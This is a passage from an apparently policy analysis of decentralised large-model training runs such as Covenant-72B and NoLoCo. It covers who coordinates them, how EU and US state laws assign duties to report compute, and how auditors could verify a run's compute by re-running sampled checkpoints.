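The Covenant-72B run came much closer to letting anyone join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants joined without anyone's approval through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. However, Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so a full round of 20 participants used at least 160.

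Anyone could offer work to this run, but a validator scored the participants' updates, selected up to 20 per round and announced the selection. On average, 24.4 participants were active in each round and 16.9 had their updates selected. Each participant downloaded the selected updates and averaged them on its own machines. The choice of updates was central, although the run looks decentralised because no central server sent out a finished average. Averaging is simple arithmetic that everyone can repeat with the same result, so the validator still controlled what went into the model.

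Covenant AI also made important decisions during the run. Fewer participants joined than planned, so the team extended the schedule by holding the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, constant for 13,500 steps. When progress slowed after about 110,000 steps, the team reduced the strength of the outer updates from 1 to 0.65. It also prepared and hosted the data and released the model under an open licence. Although entry was open, Covenant AI was a coordinator by any reasonable definition.

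The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the architecture method, which is roughly a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but well above the 10²³ at which the Commission usually counts a language model as general-purpose. The team later trained a chat version separately on 14.8 billion tokens, which added just over 1%. The updates that the validator rejected could add more. If the 1.1 trillion tokens cover only selected updates, and every active participant trained for the full round, the chips performed up to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. However, some rejected participants may have copied others' work instead of training, so the true figure could be much lower.

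The number of participants is uncertain. The blockchain shows at least 70 accounts that contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound, because an account can change hands during the run. The true number could also be lower, since one organisation could operate several accounts. The public record is good evidence of which account submitted an update, but not of who owns the chips.

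### Averaging in pairs

All the runs described so far bring every selected update together in some way. Gossip methods avoid this by letting workers exchange updates in small, changing groups. In the earlier example, workers A to D arrived at 0.46, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.44 for one parameter. If A and B average their values, both get 0.47, while C and D both get 0.43. If A then averages with C, and B with D, all four have 0.45, the average of the original values, although no worker received all of them. In a real run, the workers keep training between exchanges, so their copies of the model move close together without becoming identical.

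*NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind. After every 50 steps of training, each worker exchanges updates with one randomly chosen partner. It then moves in the direction of the pair's average update and towards the average of their earlier parameters. The method also divides each copy of the model into stages and sends every batch along a random route through stages on different machines, which spreads information among the copies. The remaining differences between the copies shrink as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

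The largest test of NoLoCo trained a model of 6.8 billion parameters on 64 chips. It ran for 25,000 steps of two million tokens each and took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. On a standard collection of web text, NoLoCo reached a perplexity of 16.6, compared with 17.3 for DiLoCo and 15.7 for training with constant synchronisation. In this comparison, NoLoCo's workers exchanged updates twice as often as DiLoCo's, but each exchange involved only two workers. At 100 megabits per second, a typical home internet speed, a NoLoCo training step took a quarter as long as a DiLoCo step.

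*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that a reimplementation of NoLoCo without the random routes got much worse results than DiLoCo. The perplexity was 22.65 with NoLoCo's published settings, and training diverged after about 5,000 steps with DiLoCo's settings. The main suspected cause is a part missing from NoLoCo's version of momentum, but the paper does not confirm this by experiment. It is therefore still uncertain whether a large model can be trained well without a common average.

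NoLoCo also had an obvious coordinator in practice: Gensyn, a startup whose staff wrote the paper and ran the experiments on H100 clusters with an artificially slowed network. A gossip run among strangers would still need a way to form the random pairs. The workers could calculate the pairs from a shared random number, but they would first have to agree on that number and on a list of participants. In Psyche, the contract provides both. The gossip run would also end with many slightly different models, and someone would have to choose which one to publish.

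The table compares the six runs. For Photon, it shows who holds each function when independent institutions use the system as its designers intended.

| | GPT-4.5 | Photon | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience (Psyche) | Covenant-72B | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Unpublished | 7 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 6.8 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | Unpublished | About 10²¹ | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ at 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 2 × 10²¹ |
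| Participants | One company | 4 | Up to 14 at once | Unclear (24 nodes in a later run) | At least 70 accounts, up to 20 per round | One company, 64 chips |
| Code | OpenAI | Photon's developers | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Gensyn |
| Data | OpenAI | Each institution | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Gensyn |
| Admission | OpenAI | Aggregator's host | Prime Intellect | Central screening | Open, but a validator selects updates | Gensyn |
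| Combining updates | OpenAI | Aggregator | Workers together | Each worker | Each worker, from the selected updates | Pairs of workers |
| Payment | OpenAI | Each institution | Unclear | Unclear | Bittensor, in tokens | Gensyn |
| Stopping | OpenAI | Aggregator's host | Prime Intellect | Contract pauses, Nous Research sets the programme | Covenant AI | Gensyn |
| Release | OpenAI | Institutions jointly | Prime Intellect | Psyche Foundation | Covenant AI | Gensyn |

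The row for combining updates varies most, and it is usually what engineers mean when they call a system decentralised. In most of the other rows, one company appears repeatedly. Such companies are easy to find. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn and $20 million for Prime Intellect.

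### Who can change the program

If a program such as a smart contract coordinates a run, the next step is to find out who can change it, because the program can't respond to a regulator or pay a fine.

On Solana, the blockchain that Psyche uses, whoever installs a program normally keeps a cryptographic key that lets them replace its code. They can pass this key to someone else, share control of it with a group, or give it up permanently. *Democratizing AI* does not name the holder of the key to Psyche's contract. If Nous Research has it, the company could change the rules for admission or stop the contract from assigning work, and the contract would be no more independent than other software the company operates. An auditor should ask who holds the key before accepting a contract as the run's coordinator.

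Control can also lie with the people who maintain the blockchain a run depends on. In April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant AI left Bittensor in a public dispute over such control. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that three people managed upgrades to the network through a multisig, a system in which a change takes effect only when enough keyholders sign. Bittensor presented this arrangement as distributed governance. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked.

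Dare accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, the parts of the network it ran. Dare also accused Steeves of removing the team's powers to moderate its own community channels, retiring its infrastructure, and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company. Steeves did not address these claims in his first public replies. He wrote that the departure would lead to the first "headless" subnets, and that Bittensor would introduce a system in which a team's long-term commitment of tokens determined project ownership.

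Dare was a party to a business dispute, and The Block did not confirm his account of what Steeves had done. But the role of the three keyholders does not depend on that account, and three people are few enough for a regulator to identify and contact. The episode also shows how much power comes with payment. TAO fell by about 15% within two hours of the announcement, which reduced the value of earnings for every contributor, including those who had no part in the dispute.

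In a run like Covenant AI's, the organisation that can count the compute may be different from the people who can stop the run. Covenant AI was the better party to ask for a compute report. It knew the model, the data and the schedule, and it could take its team elsewhere and continue. The network's keyholders might have been able to cut off payments or block the run, but they had no particular reason to know how many tokens it had processed.

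### If nobody can change it

The hardest case would be a contract whose key no longer exists. Nobody could change its rules, so there would be no one to order to do it. Kryś and colleagues call the general version of this the "no off-switch" problem and know of no clear solution.

Contributors can end a Psyche run by leaving, because the contract returns to its waiting phase if too few workers remain. The run also depends on someone to provide the data. A regulator could approach the contributors and data providers, or the cloud companies that rent chips to them, but would have to find enough of them to stop the run. Contributors abroad might ignore the request.

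Losing the key would also make the run itself harder to manage. Covenant AI adjusted its training twice in response to events, and with an unchangeable contract it would have had to write rules for those events in advance. A serious error in the contract's code would be permanent. Contributors could start a new contract from the latest checkpoint, but somebody would have to write it and persuade the others to switch, and that person would be acting much like a coordinator. People who want to train a good model therefore have a practical reason to keep some control, though that reason would weaken if training became routine enough to need no intervention.

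An unchangeable contract might even make the counting easier, because it could record the tokens assigned to each account and publish the total. No one would automatically be responsible for that total, but the law could assign responsibility to one of the people who wrote the contract, started the run or published the model.

Kryś and colleagues could not find a fully decentralised network in July 2025, and none of the runs in the table is one. Anyone could join Covenant-72B, but updates were selected centrally and a company was in charge. Psyche's workers combined their own updates but had to pass a central screening. NoLoCo removed the common average, but one company controlled the whole experiment. The evidence for Steeves's "headless" subnets is an announcement from April 2026, which is not enough to overturn the 2025 judgement.

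### How large these runs can become

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run over the internet, in both compute and model size. The size claim is safe as of March 2026, but the compute claim is less certain. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest earlier runs. The top of that range presumably refers to Consilience and exceeds Covenant-72B's total. It is also twice the compute that 1.2 trillion tokens would imply for Consilience's 40 billion parameters. The Psyche Foundation has published two separate versions of that model, which might explain part of the difference.

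Epoch AI bases its figure of 20-fold annual growth on a 600,000-fold increase in the compute of decentralized projects since 2020. It uses "decentralized" for any training that pools computers over the internet, even if the run has a coordinator. Frontier training has grown about fivefold a year and was roughly 1,000 times larger than decentralized training at the end of 2025. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will keep growing this fast for that long, because someone would have to assemble an enormous number of chips.

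Epoch AI estimates how large training networks could grow by comparing them with two large earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that growth could continue at its current pace for three to six years.

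This estimate starts from Epoch AI's figure for the effective speed of Covenant AI's network, which needs correcting. Epoch AI puts the speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times below a frontier data centre, but the paper on Covenant-72B implies about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. In a full round, 20 participants each took 30 steps with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That makes 236 million tokens, or about 10²⁰ FLOP, in a round that took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

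At Epoch AI's figure, the entire run would have taken six days, but at the pace given in the paper, the first 110,000 steps alone took almost eight weeks. Epoch AI's growth factor of 30 also fits the lower speed of 8 × 10¹⁶, because folding@home's peak was 30 times that. Epoch AI's figure is probably too high by a factor of ten. If so, the network was nearly 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre.

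The comparison with folding@home has its own weaknesses. Kryś and colleagues warn that the network's speed does not carry over to AI training, because protein simulation is a very different workload. Its 280,000 graphics chips could work on separate problems, while the workers in a training run have to keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI's calculation also assumes that the network would sustain its peak speed for 100 days.

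Adding workers also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which DiLoCo with eight workers performed as if it had 1.5 times less compute than with one. Extrapolating to 10,000 workers suggests they would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to train an equally good model. Methods for reducing traffic further, such as sending only the largest changes, also reduce quality somewhat, and nobody has yet tested all of them together at scale. A FLOP threshold would therefore tend to overstate the capabilities of a model trained on such a network.

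Networks for reinforcement learning, in which most machines only generate attempted answers, can already use many more participants. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate answers, and these consumed four times as much compute as the training nodes. A report that covered only the training nodes would have included a fifth of the run's compute. The company returned to a centralised setting for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

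The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is much closer than the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach it, a gap that closes in about one year at the growth rate Epoch AI measured. A simple extrapolation from March 2026 puts the first such run in the spring of 2027. The run would take about four years on Covenant AI's network as it was, so the date depends on whether someone can assemble a network many times larger.

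## Who is legally responsible for the report

A coordinator can usually work out how much compute its run used, but it has to report the figure only if a law requires it. The relevant laws are the EU's AI Act and three US state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. The AI Act places duties on whoever brings a model to market, while the state laws place them on whoever trains a model or starts its training. None of these definitions mentions a coordinator, so lawyers have to check how the wording applies to each run.

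### The provider under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the responsible party is the provider. The European Commission's guidelines quote the Act's definition of a provider as a person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, and a free release can qualify. Uploading the weights to a public website for download in the EU counts, and the provider is then the developer that uploaded them, not the website's owner.

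Legal responsibility for the report does not depend on where the chips or the provider are located, although a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there before release. An open licence removes some paperwork for smaller models, but not for models with systemic risk.

A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, for example by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. But it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

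### Two weeks' notice

Large training runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its compute. If a developer plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then decides to add a site that will raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, the two weeks start when it makes that decision, even if the run will not cross the threshold for months.

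The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations. The two-site run in the earlier example, at 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would appear as 1.0 × 10²⁵. The guidelines do not list sites, chips, parameters or tokens among the required contents, but they strongly advise a provider that contests its classification to include the number of parameters and training examples. An auditor would need these numbers to compare the two counting methods. If a provider accepts its classification, the Commission may have to request them separately.

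A developer whose estimate stays below the threshold sends the Commission no notice. If the developer leaves out a site and its estimate falls just under 10²⁵ as a result, the Commission receives no figure to check.

The notice is due before training, but a developer becomes a provider only later, by placing the model on the market. Under the guidelines, anyone who trains such a model intending to place it on the market should submit a notice. A company's business plans will usually show that intention. In a network of strangers, it may be unclear whether anyone has decided to release the model, or who would release it.

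### What the Commission can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative, and the provider may face a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

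In its guidelines, the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", with informal contact during training. It published them a year before its enforcement powers took effect, so they describe only how it planned to enforce the Act.

### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", people who have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must also have used, or intend to use, at least that much computing power, so the law can cover someone who has only started the training. A company that launches such a run on its own or rented chips meets the computing power condition from the first day. If someone launches a run on strangers' computers, a court would have to decide whether that person "uses"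 the strangers' chips.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's definition. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers anyone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using that much computing power, and does not specify who must have used the power. This wording would better suit a training run on strangers' computers. However, the governor signed a later version in July 2026. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the final definitions as close to those of the other two states, so the difference may not have survived.

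New York law and the Illinois bill define "person" broadly enough to include joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". California's AI chapter does not define the word.

In California and New York, many of the duties and the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates are organisations that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

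SB 53 does not require developers to tell anyone how much compute a model took. It uses compute to determine who is covered, and developers initially decide for themselves whether they are. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and in doing so must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement, which in New York is mainly about their identity and ownership. Each state's regulator can require other information in the statement, so either could ask for a compute figure.

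The original RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, but New York dropped that requirement in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois then became the first state to require such audits. Under the engrossed bill, a large developer must hire a technically competent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs.

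Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315's audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is fair for safety procedures but less so for compute, because the audit covers the developer's safety framework and transparency reports, which need not contain a compute figure. Only a company that accepts that it is a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor, so a company that wrongly puts its largest run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not hire one.

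| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market | Whoever trains a model or initiates its training | Same as California | Similar, with different wording in the engrossed bill |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Compute figure goes to regulator | Yes | No | Only if the regulator asks | Only if the regulator asks |
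| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only California's is in force in December 2026, and only the state's Attorney General can seek fines under it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General alone. Federal action could invalidate all three laws. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named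 California's and New York's as prime targets. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the laws remain valid until Congress or the courts act.

### One company with five sites

Suppose a company plans to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of five sites, two of which it rents. Each site stays well below 10²⁵, but the whole run will take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The company is the provider because it develops the model and intends to sell it in the EU under its own name. It must send the Commission a single figure for all five sites within two weeks of settling the plan. The owners of the rented sites have no duty to notify, because they neither develop nor sell the model. If a subsidiary operates some of the sites for the company, the company is still the provider, because it is having the model developed.

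The state laws do not apply to a run of this size. If the run were ten times larger, the company would be a frontier developer under California law as soon as it started training, because it would intend to use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### A university consortium with a lead partner

Suppose four universities train a model together, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total. One of them, the lead partner, runs the aggregation server and publishes the weights. Under the guidelines' rule for collaborations, the lead partner would normally have to send the notice as coordinator, but in some cases the consortium itself might be the provider.

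The guidelines do not explain when the consortium should take the coordinator's place. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's commentary, only repeats that this depends on the case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that contractual arrangements matter, which is plausible but not part of the guidelines' rule. Under the definition of provider, the consortium is the stronger candidate if it is a legal entity and the model appears under its name. If the consortium exists mostly in name, the lead partner is the better choice, because the provider has to be able to answer questions and pay a fine.

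The rule makes the lead partner responsible for the total but gives it no right to see the other universities' records. If one university failed to report its share, the lead partner would calculate a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and conclude that it didn't need to give notice. The consortium agreement should therefore require every member to estimate its compute use before training and report actual figures during it.

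The universities might argue that a free research release is not a commercial activity. The guidelines lend this some support, because the Commission removed several research models by academic and non-profit groups from its examples on the grounds that they did not represent what the Act should cover. The argument would be much weaker if the universities also licensed the model to companies.

A larger consortium run could fall under the state laws. New York exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research, but California has no such exemption. The revenue test could also exclude the consortium from many of the duties. If no university controls the consortium, the universities are not its affiliates and their revenue does not count. The lead partner could still be a large frontier developer itself, because it initiated the training and may have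 more than $500 million in revenue.

### An open network with public weights

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the software lets anyone contribute and the weights are public. Suppose such a run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the state laws relevant. That is about 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs described earlier. At least six kinds of participant could be responsible.

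**The protocol's author** does not become a model's developer just by writing general training software. An author who also chose the model's design and launched the run would have "initiated the training" under the state laws. To be covered in California and New York, that person must also have used, or intended to use, at least 10²⁶ operations, so the author of a small experiment that others later expanded might not be covered. Under EU law, the author is a provider only if the model also goes on the market under the author's name.

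**A foundation** is the strongest candidate for legal responsibility in the EU if it commissioned the run and publishes the weights under its own name, because it then has the model developed and places it on the market. The Psyche Foundation is in a similar position as publisher of the much smaller Consilience model, though Nous Research made the main decisions. A foundation that only pays for a website neither has the model developed nor places it on the market. In the American states, a foundation that launched the run could be a frontier developer, but it would probably have too little revenue to face the main fines.

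**Key holders** can change or stop the program that runs the network. None of the four laws bases the duty to report on that power, and holding a key does not count as training a model or placing it on the market. Key holders may therefore have no duty to report a run, even though they are the people best able to carry out an order to stop it. This changes if they use the key to launch a run, because they then initiate its training.

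Validators help to develop the model if they decide which updates enter it. An organisation that operates the only validator closely resembles a coordinator, and the EU's rule on collaborations could make it the provider if the collaboration releases the model. If the network has hundreds of validators, each has little influence on the model, and checking updates does not count as placing a model on the market.

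**Worker operators** literally perform the training. But California and New York count the computing power that each person used, and one of 20 equal workers would have used only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In New York, a regulator could argue that the workers are a "group of persons acting in concert", whose combined total exceeds the threshold, because they deliberately merge their updates into one model that none of them could train alone. However, they may never have communicated except through software, and "in concert" suggests some kind of agreement. Even if a court accepted the argument, the law does not specify which member of the group has to file the documents. The law also requires a connection to New York, but a single worker there might be enough, since it covers models developed even partly in the state.

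Under the EU definition, a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and must place it on the market under its own name, so being the first to place it on the market is not enough. A stranger who copies the finished weights to a website has not developed the model or had it developed. A worker whose machine uploads the first copy did help to develop it, but if the upload goes to a foundation's account, the model carries the foundation's name. If the weights appear under no name, nobody clearly fits the definition.

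The guidelines provide a partial substitute. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, another company that builds the model into a system it sells in the EU is treated as the model's provider. That company would have to estimate the compute of a training run it took no part in, and public weights show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The rule is unlikely to apply to weights on a website open to European users, because those weights are already on the EU market.

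A network will often have a foundation or company that fits the EU definition, and someone who fits the American ones because they launched the run. But no one can be identified under these definitions if the network's founders stay anonymous and nobody attaches their name to the model.

### When independent parties train in turn

Several parties can also train the same weights one after another. The one-third criterion for modifiers mentioned earlier then determines whether a later party becomes a provider. The Commission made this threshold relative to the original training compute because a given amount of extra data takes more compute to process in a larger model.

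If independent firms A and B ran the two sites of the earlier example one after the other, neither would normally have to notify the Commission, although the final model took 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A's model stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, and B added too little compute to become a provider. The compute criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that B had changed the model's capabilities significantly. If B added 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 49% of A's 8.2 × 10²⁴, it would become the provider. B would then have to report 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the compute used to train the weights it inherited also counts.

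Suppose that in a longer chain, the first firm uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and three others in turn each add 30% of the compute used so far. The total rises to 6.5 × 10²⁴, then 8.5 × 10²⁴, and finally 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last firm's contribution is 30% of the compute behind the model it received but 51% of the compute behind the first model in the chain. The guidelines don't specify which of these models is the "original model", so it is unclear whether the last firm is a provider.

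Under the guidelines, a modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it must compare its own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and with a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. If firm B knew nothing about firm A's compute, it would become a provider after only 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so B has a good reason to ask A for the figure.

The one-third criterion applies only if the modifier is independent of the original provider and does not act on its behalf. Firms that planned the relay together look more like a consortium, whose coordinator would have to report the combined total. An auditor who suspects compute structuring should therefore look for a shared schedule, payments or a contract between the firms.

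The state laws have a similar gap. If one firm trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 3 × 10²⁵, the model's total exceeds 10²⁶. Under the most literal reading of California's and New York's definitions, neither firm is a frontier developer, because neither exceeded 10²⁶ on its own. The Illinois bill could cover the second firm, because its wording depends on the total computing power used for the model and not on each firm's share.

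### Does a duty to report need a coordinator?

These difficulties suggest a more general argument that a duty to report can't work without a coordinator:

1. A duty to report must fall on someone whom a regulator can identify and penalise.
2. It is reasonable to impose the duty only on someone who can find out the run's total compute.
3. Only a coordinator can find out that total.
4. A fully decentralised run has no coordinator.
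5. Therefore, nobody can reasonably have a duty to report the compute of such a run.

A law can define a group as a person, as New York's does, but a regulator still needs an identifiable person to contact.

This person doesn't necessarily need to know the exact total. The Commission already accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, and its rule for modifiers gives them a default value when they can't learn the real one. A law could also set a default for whole runs, for example by presuming that a model above a certain size exceeds the threshold unless its publisher shows otherwise. Such a rule would be unfair to some publishers, but it would give them a strong reason to use only networks that keep good records.

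The claim that only a coordinator can find out the total is the weakest part of the argument. As the case of the unchangeable contract showed, a network's software could publish the token counts, and anyone could use them to calculate the total.

Lawmakers can therefore give the duty to someone else, such as the distributor, meaning whoever publishes the model or builds it into a product. The EU already does this when the original developer has excluded the European market. Distributors are easy to find because they want customers, but they may become involved only after training has finished, and a model that its makers keep for themselves has no distributor.

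The law could instead give the duty to the companies that rent out chips. They are involved from the start, and a regulator could require them to report large customers. But each company sees only the work on its own machines. If a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP were split equally among 20 workers who each rented from a different company, each company would see 6 × 10²³ FLOP and might not know that the jobs belonged together. The regulator would have to combine the reports, which would still leave out workers who own their chips.

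The argument therefore fails for reports that arrive after training, but it partly holds for the advance notice that the EU requires. Only someone who knows the plan can estimate a run's compute before it starts. This person need not coordinate the whole run, because even a fully decentralised network needs someone to choose the first model and start the training. The state laws cover this role with the words "initiated the training of", which would be a useful addition to the EU's definition. But the person who starts an open run may not know how many others will join, and if the run outgrows the original plan, there may be nobody responsible for updating the estimate.

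## Checking a coordinator's report

Suppose the coordinator of the two-site run reports 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator sends an auditor to check the figure. If the coordinator has recorded the run in a form that it can't alter afterwards, the auditor can repeat a small, random part of the run. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run to see whether it produces the same model, which would take another 60 days on 5,000 chips.

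### An audit from start to finish

The record relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish a secret file's fingerprint, called a commitment, and later show that the file hasn't changed.

In a DiLoCo run, the rounds between exchanges divide the work into convenient pieces. Suppose the two-site run has five workers with 1,000 H100s each, four at site A and one at site B. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, or about every 43 minutes, the 60 days contain about 2,000 rounds. If a segment is one worker's 500 steps in one round, the run has about 10,000 segments of about 10²¹ FLOP each.

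The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the coordinator commits to the code and its settings, the starting weights, the data, and the order in which each worker will read the data. It also commits to the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices.
2. In every round, each worker saves a checkpoint before and after its 500 steps, and the coordinator publishes the hashes. The checkpoints include the optimiser's internal state, because the parameters alone are not enough to continue the training exactly.
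3. After the coordinator has published all the hashes, the auditor picks segments at random.
4. The coordinator hands over the starting checkpoint and the data for each chosen segment. The auditor confirms that they match the hashes and runs the 500 steps again.
5. The auditor compares the result with the checkpoint that the worker saved, and repeats the averaging for that round.
6. The auditor calculates the total from the number of segments and compares it with each site's records of chips, power and network traffic.

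If the coordinator can't produce a checkpoint, the auditor should count the segment as false. If the auditor picked a replacement instead, a dishonest coordinator could claim to have lost any checkpoint it did not want to show.

Repeating the averaging exposes a coordinator that hides one of its workers. In the earlier example, workers A to D arrived at an average of 0.45 for one parameter. Without worker D, the average of the other three would be 0.453, which doesn't match the next shared checkpoint. The coordinator can't remove rounds from the middle of the record either, because each round has to start where the previous one ended. It could cut rounds off the end, but then the last checkpoint would differ from the model it releases. (If it never releases the model, the auditor has nothing to compare.)

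Compute that contributes to the model only by producing training data is harder to detect. If site B generated private training text for site A, the text would be in the committed dataset, but the record would not show how much compute B used to generate it.

Repeating 60 segments would take 1,000 H100s about 43 hours, or 0.6% of the run's compute. Storage is more of a burden, because one copy of the 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. 10,000 copies take two petabytes, and the optimisers' internal state adds more. The coordinator could save only every tenth round, but to check a segment in the tenth round, the auditor might then also have to repeat all five workers' segments in the previous nine rounds, for a total of 46 segments instead of one.

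A coordinator makes verification simpler. It can fix one data order for all five workers before the run starts and keep a single series of shared checkpoints. When a segment fails verification, the auditor can ask the coordinator for an explanation, and the regulator can penalise the coordinator.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, meaning that the recorded steps do not lead to the recorded result. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the auditor picks k segments, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

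1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false and the auditor checks 60, the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. The length of the run does not matter, so 60 checks work as well for a million segments as for 10,000. (The exact chance is slightly higher if the auditor never picks the same segment twice.)

Smaller frauds take many more checks to detect. For a 95% chance of detection, the auditor needs 299 checks if 1% of the segments are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 60 checks would miss it more than 99% of the time. This is tolerable for a compute total, because one segment is only 0.01% of the run. A coordinator would have to invent hundreds of segments to inflate its total noticeably.

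The formula assumes that the auditor chooses segments at random, and only after the coordinator has committed to every segment. A coordinator that knew the 60 segments in advance could compute those honestly and make up the other 9,940. The formula also assumes that a check never misses a false segment. If checks detected only half of the false segments examined, the 95% chance of detection would fall to 78%.

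### From proving ownership to policing training

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The scheme was designed to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else claimed to own, and to help those who send work to computers they don't trust. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used at each step, with hashes of the data. A verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and accepts the result if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones.

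For each pass over the data, Jia and colleagues' verifier checks the segments in which the weights changed most, because genuine updates tend to be small and a forger taking shortcuts would tend to make large jumps. The sampling formula doesn't apply to their algorithm because the segments aren't chosen at random. The algorithm also offers no particular protection against a false segment with small changes. Researchers later showed that early proof-of-learning schemes could be forged, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

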